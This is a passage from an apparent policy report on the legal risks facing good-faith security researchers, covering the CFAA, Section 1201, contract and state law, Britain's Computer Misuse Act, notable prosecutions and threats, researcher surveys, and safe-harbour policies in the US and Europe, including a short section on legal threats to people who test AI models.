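Bates ruled that breaking a website's terms was not a crime, but added that it might still have consequences under other federal and state laws. The most obvious is liability for breach of contract. A customer who clicks "I agree" has usually made a contract, and she breaks it if she probes the site for weaknesses when the terms forbid it. The company does not have to show that she bypassed an access barrier or intended harm, and it faces a lower standard of proof than a prosecutor.

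A company that sues a researcher for breaking its terms of use usually has difficulty showing what the breach cost it. Courts compensate for losses in contract cases and do not normally punish, so a researcher who looked at one page and reported it may owe very little. But the company can also ask for an order forbidding further tests, and some terms make the user pay the company's legal costs. Without such a clause, each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, so a researcher can spend her savings on legal fees even if she wins. The company can also close her account without going to court.

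Terms of service are harder to enforce against a researcher who never clicked to accept them. Some sites only link to their terms at the bottom of the page, and courts are often reluctant to hold visitors to terms they had no good reason to notice. Someone who has signed a confidentiality agreement, such as an employee or a participant in a private bug bounty, faces more risk than someone who only clicked to accept terms, because she may break the contract by talking about a flaw she had full permission to find.

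States also have their own computer crime laws, and these do not all follow the CFAA. California's applies to anyone who knowingly accesses a computer and, without permission, takes, copies or uses data from it. It lets the owner sue for damage or loss, with no $5,000 minimum. A researcher in Ohio who tests a Californian company's server in Virginia may have to consider the laws of all three states, and the federal policy against charging good-faith research does not bind state prosecutors.

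State law can also increase the penalties under the CFAA. Acting to further a state crime or civil wrong is one of the grounds for raising a one-year maximum sentence to five years. A previous state conviction for unauthorised access counts as an earlier offence if the state crime was punishable by more than a year in prison.

### The British equivalent

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also depends on authorisation, but its basic offence does not require successful access. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Entering a guessed password for someone else's account is enough, even if the computer rejects it, whereas an American prosecutor would have to charge the failed guess as an attempt.

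Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, access is unauthorised if the person neither has the right to control that kind of access nor has consent from someone who does. The person must also know that the access is unauthorised. This gives some protection to a tester who honestly misread the limits of a disclosure policy, but none to one who knew they had no permission and expected the company to be grateful. Parliament included no defence for good-faith research in the Act, which it passed when professional security testing hardly existed.

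The section 1 offence carries up to two years in prison. The maximum is five years if the person intended to commit a further serious offence, such as fraud, and ten if they intended to impair a computer's operation or were reckless about doing so. Later amendments added longer sentences for serious damage, up to life in the worst cases. They also made it an offence to make, supply or obtain hacking tools for use in these crimes. Legitimate testers use many of the same tools, so a tester's intentions matter more for this offence than they do under section 1.

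Unlike the CFAA, the British Act does not create its own right to sue, so a company that wants compensation has to rely on contract or another part of civil law. This table compares the main risks for a researcher with no previous convictions who causes no damage:

| Law | Usual trigger | Who can act | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA, criminal | Obtaining information through intentional access without authorisation or beyond it | Federal prosecutors | Up to one year in prison, or five in cases such as acting for financial gain |
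| CFAA, civil | The same conduct, usually with at least $5,000 in losses | Anyone who suffers the loss | Compensation and a court order |
| Section 1201 | Bypassing a digital lock without the copyright owner's permission | Anyone injured, or federal prosecutors if the act was wilful and for gain | $200 to $2,500 per act, or up to five years in prison |
| Contract | Breaking terms the researcher accepted | The other party | A closed account, compensation or a court order |
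| State computer crime laws | Varies, but usually access or use of data without permission | State prosecutors and, in states such as California, the owner | Fines, prison or compensation |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 1 | Trying to gain access while knowing it is unauthorised | British prosecutors | Up to two years in prison |

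## Prosecutions, lawsuits and threats against security researchers

American prosecutors have very rarely sent anyone to prison for finding a flaw and reporting it, but they have charged a few researchers, and companies and public bodies have sued or threatened many more. The famous cases range from careful research to something closer to mischief. Two of the people hackers mention most often, Aaron Swartz and Marcus Hutchins, faced charges unrelated to vulnerability research.

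### Trouble over conference talks

In July 2001 the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, in Las Vegas, just after he gave a talk at DEF CON about weaknesses in the protection on Adobe's e-books. His employer, the Moscow company ElcomSoft, sold a program that removed it. After a complaint from Adobe, prosecutors charged Sklyarov under Section 1201 with trafficking in a tool for breaking digital locks. Adobe soon withdrew its support for the case, but Sklyarov spent about three weeks in jail and could not go home until December, when prosecutors agreed to drop the charges in return for his testimony. They tried ElcomSoft instead, and a jury acquitted it in 2002.

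Sklyarov's talk was research, but the charge concerned the sale of a program that unlocks Adobe's books, which is very different from telling Adobe how to fix them. A clearer case of research came a few months earlier, when the record industry threatened the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten and his colleagues under the same law. They had written a paper on defeating four kinds of digital watermark that the industry hoped to use against music copying. They withdrew the paper from one conference and published it at another later that year, according to *Research Threats*, disclose.io's archive of legal threats.

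In 2008 three MIT students, Zack Anderson, RJ Ryan and Alessandro Chiesa, planned a DEF CON talk on Boston's subway cards. Their class paper had shown that the card itself stored the passenger's balance, with no cryptographic signature to prevent forgery. Two days before the end of the conference, the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority sued them under the CFAA and complained that they had not given it enough time to fix the problem. It alleged that they had transmitted, or tried to transmit, programs that would cause more than $5,000 of damage to its computers. The students argued that "transmission" in the Act could not mean every kind of communication, and that the First Amendment protected their talk.

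A judge ordered the students not to give the talk, and they obeyed. But the conference organisers had already distributed the slides, and the authority included a copy in its complaint, which made them available on the court's public website. Ten days later another judge refused to extend the order. The authority later hired the students as consultants, according to *Research Threats*. This was good-faith research by most standards, though the authority had reason to object to the short notice. Nobody sued the teenagers who presented a new attack on the same cards at DEF CON in 2023.

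In 2013 Britain's High Court stopped Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham from publishing a way to start luxury Volkswagen cars, and his paper was not published until 2015.

### Andrew Auernheimer and the iPad addresses

Andrew Auernheimer's case involved almost the same flaw as the invoice example. In 2010 his associate Daniel Spitler found that an AT&T website revealed an iPad owner's email address to anyone who supplied the serial number of the iPad's SIM card. Spitler wrote a program that guessed one number after another and collected about 114,000 addresses. Auernheimer gave the list to the news site Gawker, which published a story about the leak.

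Federal prosecutors in New Jersey charged both men. Spitler pleaded guilty. In 2012 a jury convicted Auernheimer of identity fraud and of conspiring to violate the CFAA, and the judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison. He had served about a year when an appeals court threw out the conviction in April 2014, because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state. Neither the men nor AT&T's servers had been in New Jersey. The court therefore did not decide whether collecting the addresses was a crime, though it remarked that the trial had produced no evidence that the program got past a password or similar barrier.

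Auernheimer's conduct is hard to call good-faith research, because a handful of addresses would have proved the flaw and he took the full list to a journalist instead of reporting the problem to AT&T. The case still worried more careful researchers, because the prosecutors' theory of unauthorised access could also apply to someone who stopped after two addresses. The reversal did not help them much, since the court ruled on where the case was tried and did not settle whether that theory was valid.

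### Public officials in Iowa and Missouri

On 11 September 2019, sheriff's deputies answered an alarm at the Dallas County Courthouse in Iowa and found Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn there. The men worked for Coalfire Labs, a security firm that the state court system had hired to test its security, including at five court buildings, according to Business Record's *Arrested security testers sue Dallas County, sheriff*. They showed the deputies their authorisation papers. Their lawyer writes in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026) that six officers confirmed the story and told the men they were free to go. Sheriff Chad Leonard then arrived and, by Diaz's account, decided in less than a minute to jail them.

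Leonard insisted that he controlled the courthouse and that only he could authorise such a test, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026). The men were charged with third-degree burglary and possession of burglary tools (Security Today, *Security Testers Charged With Breaking Into Iowa Courthouses Cleared*, 2020), so computer crime law played no part. Prosecutors later reduced the charges to misdemeanours and dropped them in January 2020. The men sued the county and the sheriff, who settled for $600,000 in January 2026.

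*De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) states that the settlement confirmed that the two men's work was authorised. A settlement ends a lawsuit without a ruling on who was right, so it does not strictly confirm this, but nobody seriously disputes that they were doing a job for a paying client. Diaz calls the affair a "turf war" between the sheriff and the state's courts, and complains that the courts tried to distance themselves from the men they had hired. The men's contract with one public body did not protect them from an official of another who believed he had authority over the building.

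In October 2021 Missouri's governor, Mike Parson, held a press conference at which he accused a reporter of hacking. Josh Renaud of the St. Louis Post-Dispatch had noticed that a state website sent teachers' Social Security numbers to visitors' browsers. The numbers did not appear on the page, but they were in its source code, which any browser can display. The newspaper told the state education department and delayed its story so that officials could protect the data. Parson said that the county prosecutor and the highway patrol would investigate, and that the incident might cost the state $50 million.

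In Missouri, it is a misdemeanour to knowingly access a computer system without authorisation and intentionally examine information about another person. A reporter who checks a few teachers' records to confirm a leak could conceivably fall under this law, though few prosecutors would bring such a case. The county prosecutor closed the matter after four months without charging Renaud, who had acted in good faith by almost any definition and described those months as one of the hardest periods of his career.

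### Why Swartz and Hutchins matter to hackers

In late 2010 and early 2011, Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist, connected a laptop to MIT's network from a wiring closet and downloaded a huge number of academic articles from JSTOR, a digital library. He was not looking for security flaws. Prosecutors said he meant to put the articles on file-sharing sites. He had a JSTOR account through Harvard, and visitors to MIT could use JSTOR too. JSTOR decided not to sue, but federal prosecutors eventually charged him with two counts of wire fraud and 11 violations of the CFAA.

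Swartz died by suicide in January 2013, before his trial, and prosecutors dismissed the case. The US attorney in Boston, Carmen Ortiz, had announced in 2011 that he faced up to 35 years in prison. His lawyer said prosecutors later offered about six months if he pleaded guilty to all 13 charges. Ortiz defended her office's conduct, and the law professor Orin Kerr thought any good federal prosecutor would have brought much the same charges. Nancy Gertner, a retired federal judge, said nobody gets 35 years in such a case but questioned whether prosecutors should have brought it at all.

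Hackers learned from the Swartz case how much pressure the CFAA can put on a defendant. Someone with a good defence may still plead guilty to avoid a trial on 13 felony counts. Researchers can face the same pressure as activists, which is largely why people cite Swartz in arguments about vulnerability research.

Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, became famous in May 2017 for stopping WannaCry, malicious software that locked people's files and spread using a stolen NSA attack tool. He noticed that the program checked for a particular web address before it ran, and registered it. That August the FBI arrested him in Las Vegas as he was about to fly home after DEF CON. The charges concerned Kronos, a program for stealing bank logins that he had helped create years earlier, although many hackers suspected that the government had confused research with crime. He pleaded guilty to two counts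 in 2019, and the judge sentenced him to time already served and a year of supervision. The prosecution is therefore not evidence about the risks of honest research, but it reminded foreign hackers of Sklyarov's arrest and made some nervous about travelling to Las Vegas.

### How rare convictions are

*Research Threats* lists 75 confirmed incidents worldwide between August 2000 and May 2026, or about three a year. In many of them, a company sent a letter and then backed down, or a researcher cancelled a talk. The list includes no convictions in the United States.

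Disclose.io keeps a separate list of five incidents in which it thinks the researcher crossed a line, some of which led to prosecution. Bret McDanel told customers of a former employer, Tornado Development, about a flaw in its webmail service, and was sentenced to 16 months in prison. He had already served his sentence when prosecutors conceded on appeal that the conviction was a mistake. Stefan Puffer, who exposed an insecure wireless network at a Texas court, faced up to five years in prison, but a jury acquitted him after 15 minutes.

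Some foreign researchers have fared worse. A German programmer examining software for a client discovered that the manufacturer, Modern Solution, had left the password to a customer database readable in the program file. He reported the flaw, and published his findings after the company took the service offline. Police raided his home and took his work computers. The local court rejected the case in 2023 because the company had protected the password poorly. A higher court overruled it, and in January 2024 the local court fined him €3,000 for unauthorised access and spying on data. In Malta, police searched the homes of students who had reported flaws in FreeHour, a timetable app. The students had given the company 90 days to fix the flaws and asked whether they might qualify for a bounty. The company said it was legally advised to report the combination of the deadline and the bounty question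 to the police as a potential threat.

The archive has limits as evidence. Its editors are campaigners, and they say the Missouri prosecutor dropped charges, but he never filed any. They also count cases that have little to do with finding flaws, such as a lawsuit by the city of Columbus, Ohio, against a man who told reporters what a ransomware gang had stolen from the city. They can list a lawyer's private letter only if somebody publicises it, so the archive has probably missed far more of these letters than of convictions, which are public and attract attention.

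This record supports the sceptics up to a point. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group, made a similar argument in the mid-2010s against a copyright exemption for security research. It said that supporters had offered very little evidence that the ban on breaking digital locks was deterring good-faith testing, and that almost all software companies already had ways of working with outsiders. If companies mostly welcome reports and courts almost never convict, a researcher who avoids such testing may be overestimating the danger.

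### What researchers say about deterrence

Surveys are a better guide to deterrence than court records, because they can include people who received only a threatening letter or who abandoned a project before anyone objected. Three are particularly useful. In 2016 a working group convened by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked researchers how they report flaws and published the answers in *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*. *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017) surveyed people who had posted to security mailing lists. *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) surveyed researchers and journalists about threats from lawyers and criminals.

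| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA | 414 researchers | Might the threat of legal action keep you from working with a company to disclose a flaw? | 60% said yes |
| Gamero-Garrido and colleagues | 110 researchers | Have legal concerns kept you from studying a target? | Over 38% agreed |
| Gamero-Garrido and colleagues | The same | Has anyone threatened you with legal action over your research? | 22% said yes |
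| Gamero-Garrido and colleagues | The same | Have you been a defendant in court over your research? | Two people said yes |
| Doe and Whittaker | 90 researchers and 22 journalists | Have you ever received a legal threat? | 52% of the researchers said yes |
| Doe and Whittaker | The same | Has fear of threats, legal or criminal, affected your work? | 44% said yes |

These surveys don't establish that threats more than doubled between 2017 and 2026, because their participants may not be representative. Doe and Whittaker call their survey a pilot, and they advertised it as being about threats, which probably attracted people who had received some. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues told potential participants that their study was about the challenges researchers face, without mentioning the law. But only 8% of the 1,369 people they invited ended up in the sample, and these may have been the ones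 with a grievance.

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues took more care than most to avoid prompting complaints about legal risk. They mixed the question about legal concerns with four others, which asked whether people had passed over a target because it was unpopular, would take too long, or required data or computers they lacked. Respondents were one and a half times as likely to agree strongly with the legal reason as with the others. But 40 of the 110 strongly disagreed with it, and the researchers concluded that legal risk did not drive most people's decisions.

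About half of the survey's respondents had feared legal action at some point, and just over half of those, roughly a quarter of all respondents, had dropped or changed a project as a result. Some avoided companies with a reputation for threats, and others published anonymously. One wrote that he had "sat on a vuln for a decade". In such a case the research still happens, but the public gains nothing from it, and criminals may find the same flaw in the meantime.

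Actual threats often fail to stop people. Among those in Doe and Whittaker's survey who had received a legal threat, 63% did not retract or change their work. About 8% of the threatened group reported a lawsuit, while 69% had received a formal demand or a lawyer's letter. Some of those who backed down did so because their employer did not want a fight or because they had no lawyer to help them assess the risk. The NTIA working group likewise found that 92% of researchers generally coordinate disclosure with the company or a third party, and wrote that fear of legal action "is not a barrier per se", though it thought the fear might lead some researchers to depart from their usual way of reporting.

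The surveys partly support the sceptics, but they also show why the number of convictions is a poor measure of deterrence. Only 15% of researchers in NTIA's survey expected a bounty for reporting a flaw. Suppose a researcher who expects no payment thinks there is a 2% chance that her report will start a dispute costing $20,000 in legal fees. On average the report costs her $400, even if she is certain she would win in court. She can avoid this cost by choosing another target or keeping quiet.

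The surveys probably miss some of the people whom the law deters most, since people who left the field years ago are unlikely to read its mailing lists. The surveys also can't provide an estimate of how many flaws went unfound, and they don't show that all the abandoned projects should have gone ahead. Some deterrence is useful if it discourages people from experimenting on a hospital's live network.

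### Asking for permission first

A cautious researcher could ask the company for permission before starting. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues tested how well this works by having two academics and two independent researchers, all with established reputations, write to 75 makers of consumer technology. They analysed 53 of these requests, excluding those that may never have arrived and those where the team ended the exchange, usually because the company wanted a phone call.

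Companies granted permission to the academics in 13 of 33 cases and to the independents in two of 20. Only two of the 15 companies that agreed set no conditions. Four wanted editorial control over what the researcher published, and two required a confidentiality agreement. Another company replied that it would not "waive the rights afforded to Company" under copyright law.

The study's design may explain part of the wide gap between academics and independents. Of the academics' 33 companies, 15 already had a public disclosure policy, compared with three of the independents' 20. Companies with a policy were somewhat more likely to agree, though the sample was too small to be sure. The team must also have lost some permissions by refusing to talk by phone. Still, for researchers who want a clear promise in advance, the result contradicts the BSA's claim that almost all companies had a process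 for working with outsiders. Two people the team tried to recruit withdrew because they feared the companies would retaliate against them just for asking.

Academics have other advantages. A university's lawyers may defend a professor, and a company looks worse suing a university than suing an unknown individual. A self-employed hacker has to find her own lawyer and may bear the financial risk alone.

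### Threats against people who test AI

None of the 75 incidents in *Research Threats* concerns someone who tested an AI model. The most recent, from May 2026, involves Microsoft, a large AI developer, but concerns its ordinary software. A researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse published several unpatched flaws in Windows and code to exploit them. Microsoft responded with a statement that mentioned its Digital Crimes Unit and cooperation with law enforcement, which many security specialists took as a threat. The company later said it did not intend to take legal action over legitimate research alone.

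The clearest documented threat to people who test AI models is in the terms of service of Midjourney, which runs an image generator. Longpre and colleagues report that the company changed these terms to threaten some independent research with account suspension or legal action. Midjourney warns any user who knowingly infringes someone's intellectual property, and costs the company money by doing so, that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". This could worry a tester who asks for a scene from a famous film to find out whether the model has memorised it. But it is a general warning to customers, which is much less serious than a lawsuit against a named researcher.

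The lack of AI cases in the archive is only weak evidence that testers are safe. Independent testing of these models is a young field, and Longpre and colleagues found that developers often enforced their usage policies laxly. A developer that does object can close the tester's account, which is quicker and cheaper than hiring a lawyer and attracts less publicity. Longpre and colleagues thought the risk of losing an account might deter many researchers altogether. They also acknowledged that their evidence came from people who had chosen to do safety research, and left out those who lacked access or stayed away because they were unsure of their legal liability.

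## How ordinary security research became safer

Someone who finds the invoice flaw today has more protection than Andrew Auernheimer's associate had when he found a very similar one in 2010. Many organisations now give outsiders permission to test their systems. The US Justice Department tells its prosecutors not to charge good-faith research, and a few European countries have written protections into law. Permission is usually the best protection when a researcher can get it, because the CFAA does not criminalise access that the owner has authorised.

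### Hack the Pentagon

In the spring of 2016 the Pentagon invited outsiders to attack some of its public websites and offered to pay for the flaws they found. HackerOne recruited 1,410 participants, and the first report arrived 13 minutes after the start. Participants sent 1,189 reports, and the Department of Defense accepted 138 as valid and unique. Ash Carter, then defence secretary, said more than 250 people had submitted at least one report, in remarks the Belfer Center published as *Pentagon's First Bug Bounty Exceeded All Expectations*. He also said the department had fixed all 138 flaws a little over a month after the pilot.

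The pilot cost $150,000, or roughly $1,090 for each accepted flaw, and about half of the money went to the hackers. The Pentagon estimated that an outside firm would have charged more than $1 million for a comparable audit, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*. That estimate favoured the Pentagon's own programme, and a hired firm can also report which parts it tested and found sound, which bounty hunters have no reason to do. The hackers also sent in more than 1,000 invalid or duplicate reports, between seven and eight for every useful one. HackerOne's staff and software handled these, so the price already includes much of the sorting.

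Each participant had permission to attack the listed sites, but only while the pilot lasted. Carter therefore told the Defense Digital Service, the Pentagon's in-house technology team, to write a disclosure policy stating that hackers act legally when they report the department's security flaws. The policy, which the Pentagon published that November, offered no prize money but had no closing date.

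### Disclosure policies across the government

CISA's 2020 directive extended the idea to civilian federal agencies. It required a security contact for every .gov domain and a VDP covering all of an agency's internet-accessible systems, as CISA's *Engaging Security Researchers* explains. Many government sites displayed stern legal warnings against unauthorised use, which might well have made researchers think that reporting a flaw meant confessing to a crime. In the directive, CISA asked agencies to give "clear, warm assurances" instead.

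The directive does not bind state governments, so it would not have helped Josh Renaud in Missouri. Nor does it directly bind the contractors that run many federal systems. In July 2026 the House of Representatives passed a defence bill with a clause that would change procurement rules so that many contractors could receive reports about the federal systems they operate, though this falls short of permitting tests. *Policy Pulse* noted that the Senate's bill had no equivalent and that a very similar clause had failed in earlier negotiations between the two chambers.

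### The July 2026 guidance

In July 2026, CISA and its American, British, Dutch and Japanese partners issued guidance for private companies. It recommends a safe harbour and includes a sample clause with much the same promises as CISA's own policy for get.gov. Under the clause, a company considers research authorised if the researcher makes a good-faith effort to follow the company's policy, and the company promises not to recommend or pursue legal action.

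The word "authorised" protects a researcher more than the promise not to sue. That promise gives up only the company's own claim, so a prosecutor could still argue that the researcher had no permission. If the company has authorised the test, the prosecutor usually has no case under the CFAA. CISA and its partners mention Section 1201 in a footnote as another law the safe harbour should address, but the sample does not name it. A careful company would add a sentence about digital locks and another waiving any conflicting terms of service.

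The guidance also favours researchers on matters that companies often resist. It tells companies to accept reports from anyone regardless of age or nationality, to consider anonymous reports, and to avoid blanket non-disclosure agreements. It also recommends the widest possible scope, on the grounds that criminals ignore arbitrary limits on which addresses to test. But its list of acts that a company may prohibit includes copying any data and repeatedly accessing the system. A researcher who opens a stranger's invoice in her browser has already copied it, and she may need to open it again to confirm what she saw. The sample clause should cover her because it asks for a good-faith effort to comply, but a stricter clause used with the same list might not.

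No company has to follow any of this. *Policy Pulse* called it soft law and noted that it leaves the CFAA and Britain's Computer Misuse Act unchanged. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further by requiring manufacturers of products with digital elements to have a disclosure policy, though the policy need not include a promise not to sue researchers. Most of the Act's duties apply from December 2027.

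### How many large companies promise a full safe harbour

A count in June 2026 found that only one of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, offered a full safe harbour: Procter & Gamble. To qualify, a company had to authorise testing explicitly and address the CFAA, Section 1201 and its own terms of service. Six others, including State Farm, Intel and Boeing, got the next grade down, for a partial safe harbour. Boeing authorises testing under anti-hacking laws and waives conflicting terms, and seems to have fallen short of a full safe harbour only because it made no promise about copyright law.

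The true number is probably higher than one, because the reviewers graded just 22 companies from published text. For four of these, including Amazon and IBM, the text was a short contact file that linked to a fuller policy. The reviewers could not read the policies of Alphabet, Meta and Walmart as plain text, so they relied on a directory. Microsoft got a low grade even though its bounty page refers to a separate legal safe harbour. The policy graded for Nationwide, the American insurer, gives an email address at the British building society of the same name.

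These errors matter less for the count's other main finding, that the reviewers could find no reporting channel at nearly half the companies. Some of those companies may have had one, but a researcher who searched the usual places would have had the same trouble finding it. Companies with a VDP don't necessarily welcome research either. McKesson, a drug distributor, asks for reports in its policy but forbids people to hack its systems or to tell anyone outside the company what they found. Even Procter & Gamble requires researchers to get written permission before they publish.

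### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

An American researcher who tests a system without its owner's permission depends partly on prosecutors. In May 2022 the Department of Justice directed them for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. Under *9-48.000*, the CFAA chapter of the department's manual for prosecutors, a prosecutor should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant did, and intended to do, good-faith research.

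The department took its definition from the Copyright Office. The researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw in good faith. She must work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. And she must use what she learns primarily to promote the security or safety of that kind of device or service, or of its users. "Designed to avoid" is generous because it refers to how she planned the test, not whether something broke anyway. "Primarily" also allows secondary uses, such as a conference talk that helps her career. The policy cites looking for flaws in a device in order to extort its owner as an example of bad faith.

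The invoice researcher would need this definition because the policy says prosecutors may bring a case against someone who is allowed into only her own account on a web service but enters another person's. The policy says this applies even if the technology protecting the data didn't work, so the company's failure to check who was requesting the invoice would not protect her. Her best protection is that she stopped at one invoice and reported it. If she had taken ten thousand, she would struggle to show she had designed the test to avoid harm.

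The policy also bars prosecutors from charging someone merely for violating the terms of a service that is open to the public. It gives the example of fictional accounts on hiring websites, and Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove went to court over almost exactly this plan. The Supreme Court left open in *Van Buren* whether contracts, or only technical barriers, can put parts of a computer off limits. The policy mostly requires code or configuration to set those limits, but it makes an exception for contracts that ban someone from particular files in all circumstances. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) suggests that this exception may conflict with the reasoning in *Van Buren*. The department also considers a researcher unauthorised once the owner sends her a clear letter telling her to stop.

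The policy also makes it harder for a single prosecutor to bring a weak case. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before they charge anyone under the Act. If the section objects in writing, they must inform the Deputy Attorney General, whose approval they need if the charge is exceeding authorised access.

### What the policy does not do

The last paragraph of the policy says that it creates no rights enforceable in court. As Orin Kerr explained to Krebs on Security, a defence lawyer can try to persuade prosecutors that her client was doing good-faith research, but if they charge him anyway, she cannot ask the judge to dismiss the case on that ground. The policy covers only CFAA charges, so it would not rule out a charge of wire fraud, which Aaron Swartz also faced. It does not bind state or foreign prosecutors, and companies can still sue.

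The department can withdraw or rewrite the policy without asking Congress. It had not done so by May 2026, when the text in the manual still carried its original date. President Trump's June order on AI neither repealed the policy nor confirmed it. For *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed dozens of American and British researchers. Some doubted that improvements based on nonbinding guidance would last. The source of legal risk that the interviewees named most often was contract law, which a policy about criminal charges does not address.

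It is hard to tell how much the policy changed in practice. Kerr could not think of a CFAA case in which it would have made a substantive difference. A reader of the article replied that nobody would hear about such a case, because the prosecutor would never bring it. At least one case from before the policy might also have gone differently under it. Bret McDanel served 16 months for telling customers about a flaw in his former employer's webmail, and a prosecutor today would have to ask whether he was trying to protect them. So the department somewhat overstated its record when it announced that it had "never been interested" in prosecuting good-faith research.

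### How the policy came about

Leonard Bailey, who headed the cybersecurity unit in the department's Criminal Division and has since retired, described the policy's origins in an August 2026 talk in Las Vegas. *How Hackers Helped the DOJ Protect Security Researchers*, a write-up from disclose.io, recounts the talk. He began with the Swartz prosecution in 2012, when researchers and prosecutors had little contact and trusted each other even less. Their first real meeting ended in what he called a "kumbaya moment", in which everyone felt heard but nothing changed.

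The useful work came later, in weekly phone calls over several months in which researchers and prosecutors argued about where legitimate research ends and crime begins. They won smaller changes along the way, such as the renewal of the copyright exemption for security research. Bailey had also taken the question to a wider audience in a 2019 session, *Let's hear from the Hackers*, whose abstract invited people to tell the department what it should do next. The abstract noted that the computer crime section had helped the Pentagon with its first bounty, published a framework for writing disclosure policies, and supported a wider copyright exemption.

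Bailey helped write the policy, so he may overrate the value of talking to people like him. Krebs on Security described the policy as a response to *Van Buren*, which the Supreme Court had decided 11 months earlier, and Kerr thought a change was to be expected after that ruling. Each explanation is probably right about a different part of the policy. *Van Buren* gave the department good reason to stop charging people who break terms of service. But the ruling made a person's purpose irrelevant, so it can't explain a rule that protects research because of its purpose. The phone calls better explain that rule.

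### The copyright exemption

The same definition governs the security research exemption from Section 1201, the ban on breaking digital locks. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions for three years at a time on the Copyright Office's advice. This one dates from 2015 and at first covered only certain products, such as consumer devices, cars and some medical devices. It now covers software generally, provided that the researcher has lawfully acquired the device it runs on or has permission from the owner or operator of the computer. Someone who buys an insulin pump can therefore decrypt its software to look for flaws without asking the manufacturer. She also no longer has to satisfy the factors in the statute's own exception for security testing, such as whether she shared her findings directly with the developer.

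The exemption covers breaking a digital lock but not distributing tools for doing so, and it gives no protection from the CFAA or other laws. It is also limited to security flaws, so advocates of research on AI bias petitioned for a separate exemption. Pisaniello and colleagues describe some researchers who said the exemption did not always settle their worries.

The current exemption lasts until October 2027. On 24 August 2026 Matt Blaze of Georgetown and Steven Bellovin of Columbia, two computer scientists who had helped win it in 2015, asked to renew it until October 2030. In *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, they write that copyright holders had threatened to sue one of them over his research on voting systems during the previous three years. They also know of software makers who threatened journalists for reporting on security research. DEF CON's Voting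 Village, where visitors look for flaws in voting machines, plans to keep running each year only if the exemption continues.

Renewal looks likely, because researchers want no change to the wording and the exemption has survived every review since 2015. Even so, the arrangement is odd, because researchers must show every three years that they still need protection, and the threats they describe are useful evidence of that need. If officials declined to renew the exemption, researchers would have to rely on the statute's narrow exceptions.

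### Protection written into national law

American researchers are unlikely to get a defence in the CFAA itself soon. Whittaker (2026), in *The top highlights from Black Hat, Def Con, and BSides Las Vegas*, reports that Bailey did not expect the Act to change soon and conceded that Congress was broken. Several European countries have gone further or tried to.

Belgium has protected researchers by statute since February 2023, and the current rules, in its cybersecurity law of 26 April 2024, apply even if a system's owner has no disclosure policy. Portugal added an exemption to its cybercrime law in December 2025 through Decree-Law 125/2025. Germany's justice ministry proposed an exemption in November 2024, but the governing coalition collapsed within days and the draft lapsed. The coalition that took office in 2025 promised legal certainty for security research. Latvia's defence ministry published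 its own draft in July 2026.

| Law or draft | The researcher's purpose | Limits on testing | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | No intent to defraud or cause harm | Only what is necessary and proportionate to verify the flaw | A short notice to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre within 24 hours, and a full one within 72 |
| Portugal | Solely to find flaws and improve security, with no economic gain beyond normal professional pay | Proportionate testing, with no flooding, phishing, malware or deliberate changes to data | Immediately, to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre |
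| Germany, 2024 draft | To find a flaw and report it | Only the access needed to establish the flaw | To the operator, the manufacturer or the BSI |
| Latvia, 2026 draft | Not mentioned in the operative text | Only necessary actions, with no disproportionate burden on the system and no danger to its security, data or operation | The organisation that receives a report must notify the national authority and fix the flaw |

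The Belgian rules suit a researcher who is organised and willing to work with the state. She has one day to send the first notice, which is short if she is not yet sure what she has found. She also cannot publish without the national centre's consent. American researchers, who see publication as their main way to press a slow company, would probably find that hard to accept. The general permission does not cover some state bodies, including the intelligence services, so she needs a written agreement before she tests their systems.

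Portugal's rule about money could cause trouble for freelancers. A salaried tester can easily show that she gained nothing beyond her normal pay, but a student who hopes for a bounty from a company that has never offered one is in a less certain position. The students in Malta upset FreeHour by asking about a bounty. Portugal also requires researchers to keep any data they obtain confidential and to delete it within ten days of the flaw being fixed. This protects customers, but a researcher may have to destroy evidence she would need if the company later accused her of taking more data.

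The German draft had the lightest conditions. It set no deadline and stated that such access was not unauthorised, so a court would have found no offence. The programmer who reported Modern Solution's exposed password would have had a much better argument under the draft, although prosecutors could still have disputed whether he looked at more data than necessary.

### Latvia's draft and the problem of bad luck

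Latvia's draft would let people test systems run by essential and important service providers and by operators of critical infrastructure. It also has provisions that researchers elsewhere would like to have. Organisations could not use the terms of their own disclosure programmes to narrow the right to report, and they would have to fix reported flaws.

*Policy Pulse* objected that the draft's protection depends on what happens to the system. If a careful researcher sends one harmless request to a water company's old server and the server crashes, she could argue under the American policy that she had designed the test to avoid harm, but under the Latvian draft she has endangered the service, whatever she intended. The explanatory note says that any doubt counts in the organisation's favour and that a researcher must hold back unless she is certain an action is safe, which few people who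 test computers ever are.

The note also forbids using a flaw to check its impact. This rule would be hard to follow for the invoice flaw, because the researcher discovers the flaw by opening the stranger's invoice.

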